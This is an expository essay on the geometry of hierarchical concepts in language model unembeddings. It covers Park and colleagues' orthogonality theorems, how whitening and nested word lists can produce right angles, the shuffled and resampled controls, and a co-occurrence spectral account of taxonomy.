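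This result gives the direction a length, which is necessary for subtractions such as bird minus animal. The animal vector is a = bu. Its dot product is b², its squared length, with every animal word and 0 with every other word.

Here is an example with three tokens, where g(car) = (0, 0), g(owl) = (1, −1) and g(dog) = (1, 1):

| Concept vector | Dot product with car | With owl | With dog | Squared length |
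|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mammal, (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bird, (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The mammal vector is the animal vector plus (0, 1), which is perpendicular to it.

### Why mammal minus animal is perpendicular to animal

Theorem 8 generalises this right angle in four statements:

| Part | Perpendicular vectors |
|---|---|
| (a) | animal and mammal − animal |
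| (b) | animal and bird − mammal |
| (c) | animal − plant and bird − mammal |
| (d) | animal − organism and mammal − animal |

To derive part (a), let a be the animal vector and m the mammal vector. By Theorem 4, the dot product of m − a with a token is

- |m|² − |a|² for mammals,
- −|a|² for other animals,
- 0 for everything else.

Adding m − a to a context vector therefore raises the log-odds of any mammal over any other animal by |m|², without changing the odds among mammals or among the other animals, so m − a is a vector for the contrast between mammals and other animals. Both sides of this contrast are animals, so steering towards "animal" must not affect it. In coordinates where token and context directions coincide, m − a is also the token direction of the contrast. Adding the vector a would then shift the contrast in proportion to a·(m − a), which must therefore be zero.

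Part (b) follows by subtraction, since mammal − animal and bird − animal are both perpendicular to animal. Part (d) follows from lengths. By part (a) and Pythagoras, |m − a|² = |m|² − |a|², and the same holds for any other concept and its subordinate. With o for the organism vector, this gives

|a − o|² + |m − a|² = |m|² − |o|² = |m − o|²,

so a − o and m − a are the legs of a right triangle. The vector for "owl" is then the sum of organism, animal − organism, bird − animal and owl − bird, all perpendicular to one another.

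The last step in part (a) depends on the coordinates and doesn't follow from the steering requirement alone. Suppose we double the second coordinate of every token in the example, so that "owl" is (1, −2) and "dog" is (1, 2), and halve the second coordinate of every context vector. The probabilities stay the same. The animal vector is still (1, 0), and the mammal vector becomes (1.6, 0.8). The mammal vector's dot products with "car", "owl" and "dog" are 0, 0 and 3.2, and its squared length is also 3.2. Both vectors still steer as required, but mammal − animal is now (0.6, 0.8), which is at 53 degrees to the animal vector. Bird − mammal is still perpendicular to the animal vector.

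The causal inner product is supposed to exclude such coordinates, but its definition covers only separable concepts, and the contrast between mammals and other animals is not separable from "animal". The proof extends the property to subordinate concepts. The choice of scales also matters, because whitening sets them without a principled reason and part (a) can fail when they change.

### What the theorems assume

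The theorems assume that the model has a vector for each concept that changes that concept without changing separable or subordinate ones. Park and colleagues do not try to explain why such vectors would exist. The training loss rewards accurate predictions, and no one adds an animal vector during training. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) proposes that word co-occurrence produces approximately the same geometry, without assuming that these vectors exist.

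Exact vectors of this kind almost certainly do not exist in a large model. By Theorem 4, the animal vector must be perpendicular to the difference between any two tokens that are not animals. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so these differences almost certainly span the whole space, in which case only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. Park and colleagues also consider exact vectors unlikely. They expect dot products with the animal vector to scatter around b² for animals and 0 for other words, with a spread that is small compared with the gap. The theorems would then hold only approximately in a real model.

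### Categories as polytopes

Park and colleagues represent a category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile}, by the polytope whose corners are the vectors for those values. This is a line segment for two values and usually a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Every edge of the polytope for kinds of animal is perpendicular to the animal vector, by part (b). The polytope for {animal, plant} lies in a subspace perpendicular to the one for kinds of animal, by part (c). A taxonomy therefore becomes a set of polytopes in perpendicular subspaces, one for each branching.

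They prove that the vectors for a concept's values form the corners of a simplex, which generalises the triangle and tetrahedron, if the model can produce every probability distribution over those values. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, moving along it could not change the probability of fish without also changing the odds of mammal versus bird. If they form a triangle, moving perpendicular to the side between mammal and bird can change the probability of fish while keeping those odds the same.

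Park and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2B using word lists they generated with ChatGPT-4 and then inspected, because WordNet divides animals into less familiar groups such as chordates and invertebrates. In a three-dimensional projection, words for mammals, birds and fish clustered near the corners of a triangle. The triangle is weak evidence of semantic structure because any three vectors that do not lie on a line form one, including those for "dog", "sandwich" and "running". *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also reports polytopes for concepts that should not have them.

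### Estimating concept vectors from WordNet

For a larger test, Park and colleagues used the 593 noun and 364 verb categories in WordNet that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. The categories included plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. The researchers tested nouns and verbs in Gemma-2B but only nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, where the results were similar.

Park and colleagues whitened the unembedding vectors, then estimated each category's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding directions that separate groups. If μ is the average vector of the category's words and C is their covariance matrix, the estimated direction is C⁻¹μ, scaled to length one. The dot product of this unit vector with μ gives the length of the concept vector. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the words vary widely. For example, if μ is (1, 1) and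 the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 4, then C⁻¹μ is (1, 0.25) before scaling. A category may have only 50 words for 2,048 dimensions, too few to estimate C reliably, so they used a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix. The plain average μ also worked as an estimate of the concept vector, but the words' projections onto it varied more.

To check that the vectors generalise, they fitted each one to a random 70% of the category's words and tested it on the other 30%. They measured the projection

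g(y)·ℓ / |ℓ|²,

where ℓ is the estimated vector. According to Theorem 4, this should be 1 for members and 0 for all other words. The average was near 1 for held-out members and near 0 for random words in most categories.

The held-out members provide nearly all the evidence here. The estimator sets the length of ℓ so that the training words average exactly 1, and whitening centres the vocabulary at zero, so random words average about 0 along any direction. The held-out members could have averaged 0 too, as they did in the shuffled control. But the test is easier than it looks because the word lists contain several forms of the same word. "Dogs" can be in the test set while "dog" is in the training set, and their vectors are probably similar.

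Park and colleagues then measured the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between child and parent. As part (a) predicts, it was close to 0 for nouns and verbs in Gemma-2B and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B. How much this reveals about meaning is disputed and depends on comparisons with shuffled, random-parent and resampled controls.

The estimated vectors also had higher cosines for concepts that are close in WordNet, including siblings such as mammal and bird. Park and colleagues expected this because the mammal and bird vectors both contain the animal vector, but the theorems do not guarantee it. In the three-token example, the mammal and bird vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) both contain (1, 0) and are still perpendicular, because their remaining parts are opposite.

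The sibling cosines may conflict with Theorem 4, which requires every bird word to have a dot product of zero with the mammal vector. The estimated bird vector is close to the average of the bird words, so it should be nearly perpendicular to the mammal vector. If the two vectors are similar, steering towards "mammal" probably also makes birds more likely than cars. The projection test would mostly miss this, because few randomly chosen words belong to a sibling category.

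The method covers only concepts whose members are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method cannot represent that Babe Ruth was a baseball player, because his name takes more than one token.

### Steering at the final layer

Park and colleagues also tested the steering requirement in Gemma-2B. They took the difference between two parent vectors, such as animal − plant, scaled it to length one, and added it to the context vector. They then measured the change in log-odds between words from the two parent categories and between words from two child categories. The numbers after ± are standard deviations across pairs of words.

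| Steering direction | Change in its own log-odds | Child contrast | Change in the child's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, steering from plant to animal multiplied the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170 and hardly changed the odds of a reptile word over a mammal word. However, the theory requires no change for any pair of reptile and mammal words, and individual pairs did change, with increases for some cancelling decreases for others. A shift of one standard deviation (1.22 in log-odds) multiplies or divides the odds by 3.4. Park and colleagues also estimated these vectors from all the words in each category, including those they measured.

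These interventions take place after the last transformer block, so their effect on log-odds does not depend on the context. If v is the added vector, the log-odds of token y₁ over token y₀ change by

v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)).

One could therefore compute the whole table from the unembedding matrix without giving the model any text. The same is true of the changes in log-odds in the "king" and "queen" experiment. The near-zero effect on the log-odds of "King" over "king" and the near-right angle between gender and capitalisation are two measurements of the same property. So the steering results describe how the output layer arranges its tokens, and are not separate evidence that the rest of the network uses these directions when it processes a sentence.

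Unlike the changes in log-odds, the changes in probability depend on the context. Suppose that after "He is my" the probabilities are 60% for "father", 0.6% for "mother" and 39.4% for "friend". A steering vector lowers the logit of "father" by 2.3, raises that of "mother" by 2.3 and leaves that of "friend" unchanged. "Father" and "mother" are now at about 12% each, but "friend" has risen to 77%. Adding the same vector again brings "mother" to 60% and returns "friend" to 39.4%. No fixed change in the logits can move probability from "father" to "mother" in every context while keeping the probability of "friend" constant.

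In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) found leaks of this kind in Gemma-3-4B. When they steered a verb such as "maintain" towards "maintains" by adding a probe vector, unrelated tokens such as "to" gained probability along the way. They conclude that no flat geometry, in which one inner product applies everywhere, can fully capture how meaning is arranged in these spaces. Their alternative, dual steering, adds the probe vector to the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities, and then finds the context vector that produces this new average. They prove that, of all the ways to reach a given probe value, this one changes the model's predictions least, measured by KL divergence from the original predictions.

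For a small step, dual steering moves the context vector by a multiple of Covₓ(γ)⁻¹β, where β is the probe vector and Covₓ(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by each token's probability in context x. The causal inner product gives the same formula, except that its covariance weights every token equally. The two directions therefore agree when all tokens are equally likely, but can differ considerably in a context like "He is my", where a few tokens have nearly all the probability.

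## How much orthogonality follows from whitening, high dimension and overlapping word lists

Park and colleagues found that the vector mammal − animal was perpendicular to animal. They had whitened the unembedding vectors, which had 2,048 dimensions, and every word on their list for "mammal" was also on their list for "animal". Whitening, high dimension and nested lists can all produce right angles, whatever the words mean. We can calculate most of this effect with simple algebra, and the orthogonality that the calculation doesn't explain is the evidence about meaning.

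### What whitening keeps and what it discards

Put the unembedding vectors into a table Γ with one row for each of the V tokens and one column for each of the d dimensions, and subtract the average row from every row. The covariance matrix is then ΓᵀΓ/V, and whitening multiplies Γ by the inverse square root of this matrix. The Gram matrix of the whitened vectors is therefore

Γ(ΓᵀΓ/V)⁻¹Γᵀ = V · Γ(ΓᵀΓ)⁻¹Γᵀ = V·P.

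P is a projection of rank d. It maps any list of V numbers, one per token, to the closest linear combination of the columns of Γ.

Adding a vector v to a context vector changes the logit of each token y by v·γ(y). Apart from a constant, which softmax ignores, the list of these changes is a linear combination of the columns of Γ, so P specifies which logit changes are possible. Replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) + c leaves the set of possible changes, and therefore P, unchanged. If the context vectors span the space, the next-token probabilities determine the whitened cosines but not the ordinary ones.

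Whitening makes all the singular values of Γ equal, which discards how strong each of its patterns is. Here is an example with four tokens in two dimensions:

| Token | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| owl | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| hawk | (3, −1) | (1, −1) |
| car | (−3, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| truck | (−3, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Before whitening, the cosine between "owl" and "hawk" is 0.8, because the first coordinate, which separates birds from vehicles, is three times as large as the second. After whitening, both coordinates count equally and the cosine is 0. The average of the two birds, (1, 0), still separates them from the vehicles.

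The definition of a causal inner product requires separable concepts to be perpendicular but does not constrain the angle between related ones. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that an inner product that made all distinct concepts perpendicular would also satisfy the definition. A right angle after whitening is therefore informative only if related concepts could have been at another angle.

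Park and colleagues also repeated the WordNet measurement with Gemma's vectors centred but not whitened, and the differences between child and parent were no longer perpendicular to the parent. Their theory predicts this, since it applies only to the causal inner product. But the right angles would also disappear if whitening had created them, so the comparison does not favour either explanation.

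### The average cosine depends only on V and d

Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so P² = P. If g(y) is the whitened vector of token y, this means that

Σ (g(y)·g(y′))² = V·|g(y)|², where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

The average squared length is d, because the diagonal entries of a projection add up to its rank. If all token vectors have the same length, dividing both sides by d² shows that each token's squared cosines add up to V/d.

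For Gemma-2B, with 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, the total is 125. A token's cosine with itself accounts for 1, which leaves 124 for the other 255,999 tokens. The root-mean-square cosine is therefore √(124/255,999) ≈ 0.022, or about 1/√d. Only V and d enter this calculation, so a matrix of random numbers gives the same value as a trained one. (When lengths differ, the identity fixes the total of the squared dot products instead.)

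The total still allows related words to have large cosines. If "owl" had a cosine of 0.5 with each of 100 related words, their squared cosines would account for 25 of the 124, and the root-mean-square cosine with all the remaining tokens would fall only from 0.022 to 0.020. Training can determine which pairs have large cosines, but an average over all pairs cannot show which ones they are.

### Joy, sadness and nonsense categories

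Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq and three co-authors published *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* in 2025 on the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They ran the code from Park and colleagues' paper on hierarchies with new word lists. One list contained words for emotions, grouped under headings such as joy and sadness, and another had five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated objects each. They also ran the code with the original animal lists but replaced the unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one.

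In every case, the plots resembled those for animals, with nearly perpendicular vectors and categories at the corners of a simplex. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the published results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

Joy and sadness are the least convincing of these examples. Golechha and colleagues argue that opposites should point in opposite directions, so a right angle between them means the method is flawed. But their plot shows words for joy in the plane of the sadness and emotion vectors, without a separate vector for joy. A later calculation from the same lists estimated both vectors and found a cosine of 0.22 between them, ten times the typical size for unrelated vectors. The positive sign is reasonable, because a context such as "She was overcome with" makes both "joy" and "sadness" far more likely than "carburettor".

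Golechha and colleagues also worry that steering in both directions becomes impossible if opposites are perpendicular. Subtracting the sadness vector would do little to promote joy. But adding joy − sadness would still raise joy and lower sadness, because this difference has a positive dot product with the joy vector and a negative one with the sadness vector.

The nonsense categories weaken the evidence more, particularly the evidence from polytopes. A few vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions almost always form a simplex, and a further random vector almost never falls inside it. The existence of a simplex is therefore not informative about the categories, although its size is. Tokens that another researcher drew at random from Gemma's vocabulary also formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals.

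Averaging explains the difference in size. Suppose that n words have vectors of length one and an average cosine of ρ with one another. The squared length of their mean is

1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ.

For 100 unrelated words, ρ is about 0 and the mean has length 0.10. If ρ is 0.1, the length rises to 0.33. A category whose members are only slightly similar therefore puts its corner more than three times as far from the origin as a random list of the same size does.

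### Nested word lists

Golechha and colleagues explain the right angles with an invented taxonomy of six tokens. The token vectors a, b, c, d, e and f have length one and are perpendicular to one another. Whitening without centring always produces perpendicular vectors of equal length when there are as many independent dimensions as tokens. The first three tokens are "bleggs" and the last three are "rubes". The bleggs divide into a "lant", a "nant" and a "blip", with one token each.

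Their post uses a + b + c as the vector for blegg and a as the vector for lant. With these vectors, part (a) of the orthogonality theorem fails:

(a + b + c)·(a − (a + b + c)) = 1 − 3 = −2.

The error is in the length of the blegg vector. A concept vector's dot product with each member must equal its own squared length. For a + b + c, the dot product is 1 and the squared length is 3. For (a + b + c)/3, both are 1/3. With this correction, the example works:

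| Part of the theorem | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) blegg and lant − blegg | 1/3 − 1/3 | 0 |
| (b) blegg and lant − nant | 1/3 − 1/3 | 0 |
| (c) blegg − rube and lant − nant | 1/3 − 1/3 | 0 |

The categories are arbitrary, so the right angles cannot reflect meaning. The same holds for lists of any size. Let p be the mean vector of a parent's N words and c the mean vector of a child's n words, all of which are on the parent's list. If the word vectors have length one and are perpendicular, each shared word contributes 1/(Nn) to p·c, so

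p·c = n/(Nn) = 1/N = |p|², and therefore p·(c − p) = 0.

Park and colleagues give a version of this derivation for random vectors, which are only approximately perpendicular. Their example is a child list of "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and a parent list that adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". They use the mean of each list's vectors because their estimator gives similar vectors.

Trained word vectors are not perpendicular to each other, so nested word lists alone do not make c − p perpendicular to p. For any vectors, p·(c − p) is the average of p·g(y) over the child's words minus its average over the parent's words. It is zero only if the child's words project as far onto the parent vector, on average, as the parent's words do. This holds approximately in a shuffled vocabulary, where the child's words are a random sample of the parent's, but it need not hold for real mammals,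 which are not a random sample of animals. If mammal words projected 30% further onto the animal vector than the average animal word, and c − p were as long as p, the cosine would be 0.3. The near-zero values for trained vectors therefore support the theory's prediction that "dog" is about as much an animal as other animal words are, even though shuffled vectors give the same cosine.

That support comes from the individual categories, since an average over many of them is partly fixed in advance. If mammals, birds, fish and the other child categories divide the animal words without overlap, the parent vector p is the average of the child vectors c, weighted by word count. The values of p·(c − p), weighted the same way, must then sum to zero, so some children can have positive values only if others have negative ones.

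### Random parents and resampled lists

Park and colleagues answered the criticism by adding controls in a revision of their paper. In one, they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category and measured the cosine again. The cosines were far from 0, so they concluded that high dimension alone does not explain the right angles.

This conclusion is correct for part (a), although the control would give the same result without any meaning in the vectors. If q is the random category's vector and is perpendicular to c, then

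cos(q, c − q) = −|q| / √(|q|² + |c|²),

which is −0.71 when the two have equal length. Subtracting q puts a copy of −q into the difference, and shuffled vectors would show the same effect. Parts (b) and (c) involve only differences between siblings, which contain no such copy. Any unrelated vectors in 2,048 dimensions satisfy those two parts approximately, with or without nested lists.

The shuffled control leaves the nested word lists unchanged, so it tests their effect on the angles. With shuffled vectors, child − parent was still perpendicular to parent. Park and colleagues then estimated each category from an independently chosen 70% of its words, so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The cosines for the original vectors stayed close to 0, while those for the shuffled vectors fell to about −0.2. Park and colleagues call −0.2 highly nontrivial in a high-dimensional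 space and take the contrast as evidence that the right angles reflect meaning.

The value of −0.2 follows from the sampling. Take perpendicular word vectors of length one again, and let the child have half of the parent's N words. The parent's sample has 0.7N words and the child's has 0.35N. On average, 70% of the words in the child's sample, or 0.245N, are also in the parent's. With p′ and c′ for the means of the two samples,

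- |p′|² = 1/(0.7N) = 1.43/N,
- |c′|² = 1/(0.35N) = 2.86/N,
- p′·c′ = 0.245N/(0.7N × 0.35N) = 1/N.

The dot product of p′ with c′ − p′ is therefore (1 − 1.43)/N = −0.43/N. The squared length of c′ − p′ is (2.86 + 1.43 − 2)/N = 2.29/N, so the cosine is

−0.43 / √(1.43 × 2.29) ≈ −0.24.

N cancels and d never appears, so the high dimension of the space does not make −0.2 any more surprising. The cosine depends on the child's share of the parent's words:

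| Child's share of the parent's words | Cosine for perpendicular vectors |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.10 |
| 25% | −0.16 |
| 50% | −0.24 |
| 80% | −0.33 |

Park and colleagues also measured part (d), the angle between parent − grandparent and child − parent. Resampling again made the cosines clearly negative for shuffled vectors and left them near 0 for the original vectors. If each category has half as many words as the one above it, the same arithmetic gives a cosine of −0.27 for shuffled vectors.

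The original vectors avoid this effect because words in a category resemble one another. Suppose the parent has 100 words with an average cosine of 0.1 between them, and the child has 50 of these words, which are no more similar to one another than the parent's words are. The resampled cosine is then −0.08 instead of −0.24. More similarity brings it closer to zero, because the component the words share is the same in every sample and only the rest varies. The resampling control therefore detects that categories are clusters. This is real structure, but the test of held-out words already measures it, so the two results are not independent confirmations of the theory.

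### What disappears under shuffling

Park and colleagues fitted each vector to 70% of a category's words. The projections of the held-out words averaged close to 1 with the original vectors and close to 0 with the shuffled ones. Whitening and high dimension don't explain this difference, since they are the same in both cases.

The size of the projection also shows how similar the words must be. If the estimate is the plain mean of n training words with an average cosine of ρ, held-out words project on average to

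ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

| Average cosine ρ | Category of 50 words (n = 35) | Category of 500 words (n = 350) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A projection near 1 is thus stronger evidence in a small category, where it requires an average cosine of perhaps 0.2 or 0.3, than in a category of 500 words, where a slight but consistent similarity is enough.

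Some of this similarity may come from different forms of the same word. Suppose that the four forms of each noun, such as "dog", "Dog", "dogs" and "Dogs", have cosines of 0.6 with one another and 0 with all other words. On average, 2.1 of a held-out word's three other forms are in the training sample, and the word projects to

(2.1 × 0.6) / (1 + 2.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.56,

even though "dog" and "wolf" have nothing in common in this example. Shuffling the tokens one by one destroys this similarity too. A stricter control would keep the forms of each noun together and shuffle only the nouns. Still, word forms alone would not bring the projection close to 1 unless they were almost identical, so the reported values probably also require similarity between different words.

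The similarity between sibling categories, such as mammal and bird, is harder to explain by word forms. After shuffling, the cosines between siblings were close to 0, while those between parents and children remained.

The arithmetic of means predicts both results for the shuffled vectors. A parent with N words and a child with n of them have a cosine of √(n/N), or 0.71 if the child has half the words. Siblings with no words in common have a cosine of 0. A word with senses in both categories, such as "bass", raises the cosine slightly, but it does so after shuffling too. The similarity between siblings in the original vectors must therefore come from how the model arranges different words.

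This similarity also affects how well the model can raise the logits of all the words in a category by the same amount while leaving all other logits unchanged. P gives the best approximation to this change that the model can make. For a random list, the approximation captures a share d/V of the change, measured in squared logits, which is 0.8% for Gemma-2B. For a category of 100 words with an average whitened cosine of 0.1, it captures 8.7%. A single movement of the context vector can therefore promote such a category much better than a random list, but the result is still far from the exact animal vector that the theorems assume.

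Shuffling removes every connection between a vector and its word, including spelling, frequency, topic and meaning, so it cannot show that a taxonomy is the best description of this structure. The vectors for mammals and birds may be similar because both are kinds of animal, or because texts about nature mention both. To separate these explanations, one would have to compare WordNet siblings with categories that share topics and frequencies but have no common parent nearby in the tree.

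### Later tests of whitening

Later work has been more cautious about interpreting right angles. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, applied the causal inner product to four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They computed each of the 28 contrasts between languages, such as English to French, as the average difference between the unembedding vectors of words and their translations. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly perpendicular. They acknowledge that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce this, so they focus on the pairs that deviate from a right angle.

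Some deviations follow from arithmetic. English to French and English to German both subtract English, so their cosine would be 0.5 even if the three languages had perpendicular vectors of equal length. Of the 378 possible pairs of contrasts, 168 share a language. The other 210 are more informative, and their deviations mostly follow known relationships between languages. Contrasts involving German also overlap with the direction for capitalisation, presumably because German capitalises all nouns. This is a real regularity in the text, but it concerns spelling more than meaning.

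The context vectors also suggest that the overlaps are not random. Vectors for French and Spanish Wikipedia texts differed somewhat along the direction from Italian to Portuguese, but much less along unrelated directions, such as male to female.

Marinov and colleagues also found that the four Germanic languages form a tetrahedron approximately perpendicular to the direction for the whole family. Random word lists would produce the same result, for the reasons above. The distances within the tetrahedron are more informative, since closely related languages are closer together. All eight languages are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, so shared spellings may account for part of this pattern in the distances.

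Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, tested whitening without relying on angles between chosen concepts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of vectors, called features, and reconstructs each input as a sum of a few of them. In their version, each main feature has its own subordinate features, which can be active only when the main feature is. They trained it on the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2-2B, with 2,048 main features and 32 subordinate features for each, and gave it no word lists or categories.

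With whitened vectors, the autoencoder decomposed "Queen" into features for words such as "king", words such as "lady" and "woman", and tokens that begin with "qu". Without whitening, Muchane and colleagues found no features with a coherent meaning. This may be because the autoencoder minimises squared error. If a few patterns account for most of the variance, reproducing those patterns reduces the error most. Whitening gives the weaker patterns equal weight.

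Whitening could not have created the connection between "Queen" and "king", because the whitened Gram matrix depends only on which logit changes the model can make. A whitened random matrix would contain no such connection. The experiment therefore suggests that whitening can reveal related words as well as make unrelated ones look perpendicular. However, the evidence is weak, because Muchane and colleagues judged the features by eye, chose examples to show variety, and reported no score for either version. The test is also not independent, because Park is a co-author.

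The two studies also whitened over different sets of tokens. Muchane and colleagues first removed about 70,000 rare or meaningless tokens from a vocabulary of 256,128, while Park and colleagues gave every token equal weight. This choice affects the covariance matrix and therefore every whitened angle, so the next-token probabilities alone don't determine the angles.

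## How a taxonomy appears in the spectrum of co-occurrence counts

Nava and Wyart attribute the similarity between the vectors of related words, such as those for mammals and birds, to word co-occurrence. Words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text, and Nava and Wyart show mathematically how this could give word vectors a geometry that follows the taxonomy.

### Distance in WordNet and co-occurrence in text

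The distance between two words is the number of "is a kind of" links on the path between them. "Bird" and "animal" are one link apart, and "bird" and "fish" are two apart, because the path goes through "animal". Nava and Wyart assume that each entry of M*, the normalised co-occurrence matrix, depends only on this distance d, apart from random fluctuations:

M*ᵢⱼ = f(d), where f is positive and falls as d grows.

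To check the assumption, they counted how often nouns occur within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. They then averaged M* over about 5,000 sampled pairs at each distance from 0 to 6. The averages fell roughly exponentially, and the fitted curve is

f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d).

The last column below converts M* back into the ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence.

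| Distance | Example | Fitted M* | Observed ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.57 | 1.80 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.17 | 1.18 |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | bird, tree | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The effect is small beyond close relatives, and the curve describes averages. Individual pairs can be far from it, since "bird" and "tree" probably occur together much more than 1% above chance. Closer pairs also tend to have a more specific common ancestor, but that doesn't fully explain the effect, because M* still fell with distance when Nava and Wyart compared only pairs whose lowest common ancestor was at the same depth.

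WordNet isn't quite a tree, because some concepts have several hypernyms. For each concept, Nava and Wyart kept only the hypernym that gave the longest chain to the top. They also dropped concepts without a suitable single-token word and linked each remaining concept to its nearest remaining ancestor. This left 11,735 words, each paired with one sense.

### A taxonomy with four words

The main result already appears with four words, "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree". Suppose that each word has similarity 1 to itself, q to its sibling and q² to its two cousins, with q between 0 and 1:

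| | bird | fish | flower | tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 1 | q | q² | q² |
| fish | q | 1 | q² | q² |
| flower | q² | q² | 1 | q |
| tree | q² | q² | q | 1 |

Now give the animals the value 1 and the plants −1. Multiplying the table by this pattern gives "bird" the value 1 + q − q² − q². "Fish" gets the same value, and the plants get its negative. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 + q − 2q². We can find the others in the same way:

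| Pattern (bird, fish, flower, tree) | Eigenvalue | q = 0.25 | q = 0.085 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + q + 2q² | 1.375 | 1.10 |
| Animals against plants (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 + q − 2q² | 1.125 | 1.07 |
| Bird against fish (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 − q | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Flower against tree (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 − q | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The last column uses the decay fitted to Wikipedia, for which two links reduce the similarity to e^(−2.47) ≈ 0.085.

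The contrast between animals and plants has a larger eigenvalue than the contrast between bird and fish. This holds whenever siblings are more similar than cousins, regardless of how fast similarity decays. If the similarity between cousins is r instead of q², the two eigenvalues are 1 + q − 2r and 1 − q, and the first is larger exactly when r is smaller than q.

Each pattern, scaled to length one and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of every word's vector. At q = 0.25, the vector for "bird" is (0.59, 0.53, 0.61, 0) and the vector for "fish" is (0.59, 0.53, −0.61, 0). An embedding limited to two dimensions keeps only the first two coordinates, so it gives "bird" and "fish" the same vector but still separates them from the plants.

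### Why larger trees behave in the same way

Nava and Wyart's trees also include words for the categories, so the smallest tree with two levels of branching has seven words: "organism", "animal", "plant" and the four above. Their theorems cover binary trees of any depth, in which every word above the bottom level has two children.

The proof uses the tree's symmetry. Swapping "bird" with "fish", or the whole animal branch with the whole plant branch, does not change the distances between positions in the tree, so it does not change a matrix that depends only on those distances. Two kinds of pattern follow. A depth pattern gives all words at the same level the same value. A branch contrast belongs to one branching point. It is zero for every word not below that point, has opposite signs on the two sides, and is constant across each level within a side.

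Multiplying the matrix by a branch contrast gives another contrast at the same branching point. For example, "flower" is equally far from "bird" and "fish", so in the contrast between those two, their contributions to "flower" cancel and its entry stays at zero. Depth patterns also remain depth patterns. The eigenvectors can therefore be chosen so that each is either a depth pattern or a branch contrast at a single branching point (Theorem 1).

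With the fitted curve, the seven-word tree has these eigenvalues:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Depth pattern, all seven words positive | 3.47 |
| Animal, bird and fish against plant, flower and tree | 2.71 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Second depth pattern | 1.73 |
| Animal, flower and tree against plant, bird and fish | 1.20 |
| Third depth pattern | 1.06 |

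Theorem 2 proves part of this order for every positive, decreasing f. The strongest pattern is a depth pattern in which all words have the same sign. The strongest branch contrast at a higher branching point is at least as strong as the strongest one at any lower point.

The largest eigenvalue is the highest value that v·M*v can take for a pattern v of length one. A contrast between only the words "animal" and "plant" gives f(0) − f(2) = 1.80, the same as the contrast between "bird" and "fish", because both pairs are two links apart. Including the words below "animal" and "plant" raises the value of the higher contrast to 2.71. A higher branching point always has at least as many levels below it, so its best contrast is at least as strong.

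The theorem orders only the strongest contrast at each branching point. The table contains a second contrast between the two main branches, in which "animal" and "plant" have the opposite signs from the words below them. This contrast comes after the one between bird and fish. The proof also extends to trees in which each word has three or more children, provided all words on a level have the same number. WordNet's branches are irregular, so the result is only approximate there.

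The assumption that f is positive may partly depend on how Nava and Wyart store the data. They keep entries of M* only for pairs that occur together at least once, which apparently sets the rest to 0, although the formula for M* gives −2 for pairs that never do. Using −2 instead would lower the averages, probably most at large distances. This choice matters mainly for the depth patterns, because the order of the branch contrasts requires only that f decrease.

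### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

For their main test, Nava and Wyart sampled 15-word binary trees with three levels of branching from the taxonomy. Only 21 words had such a tree below them, and for each of these root words they sampled up to 5,000 trees. For each tree, they compared the Gram matrix predicted by the fitted curve with two measured Gram matrices, one from word2vec-like vectors computed from the 2,048 strongest eigenvectors of M*, and one from the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B.

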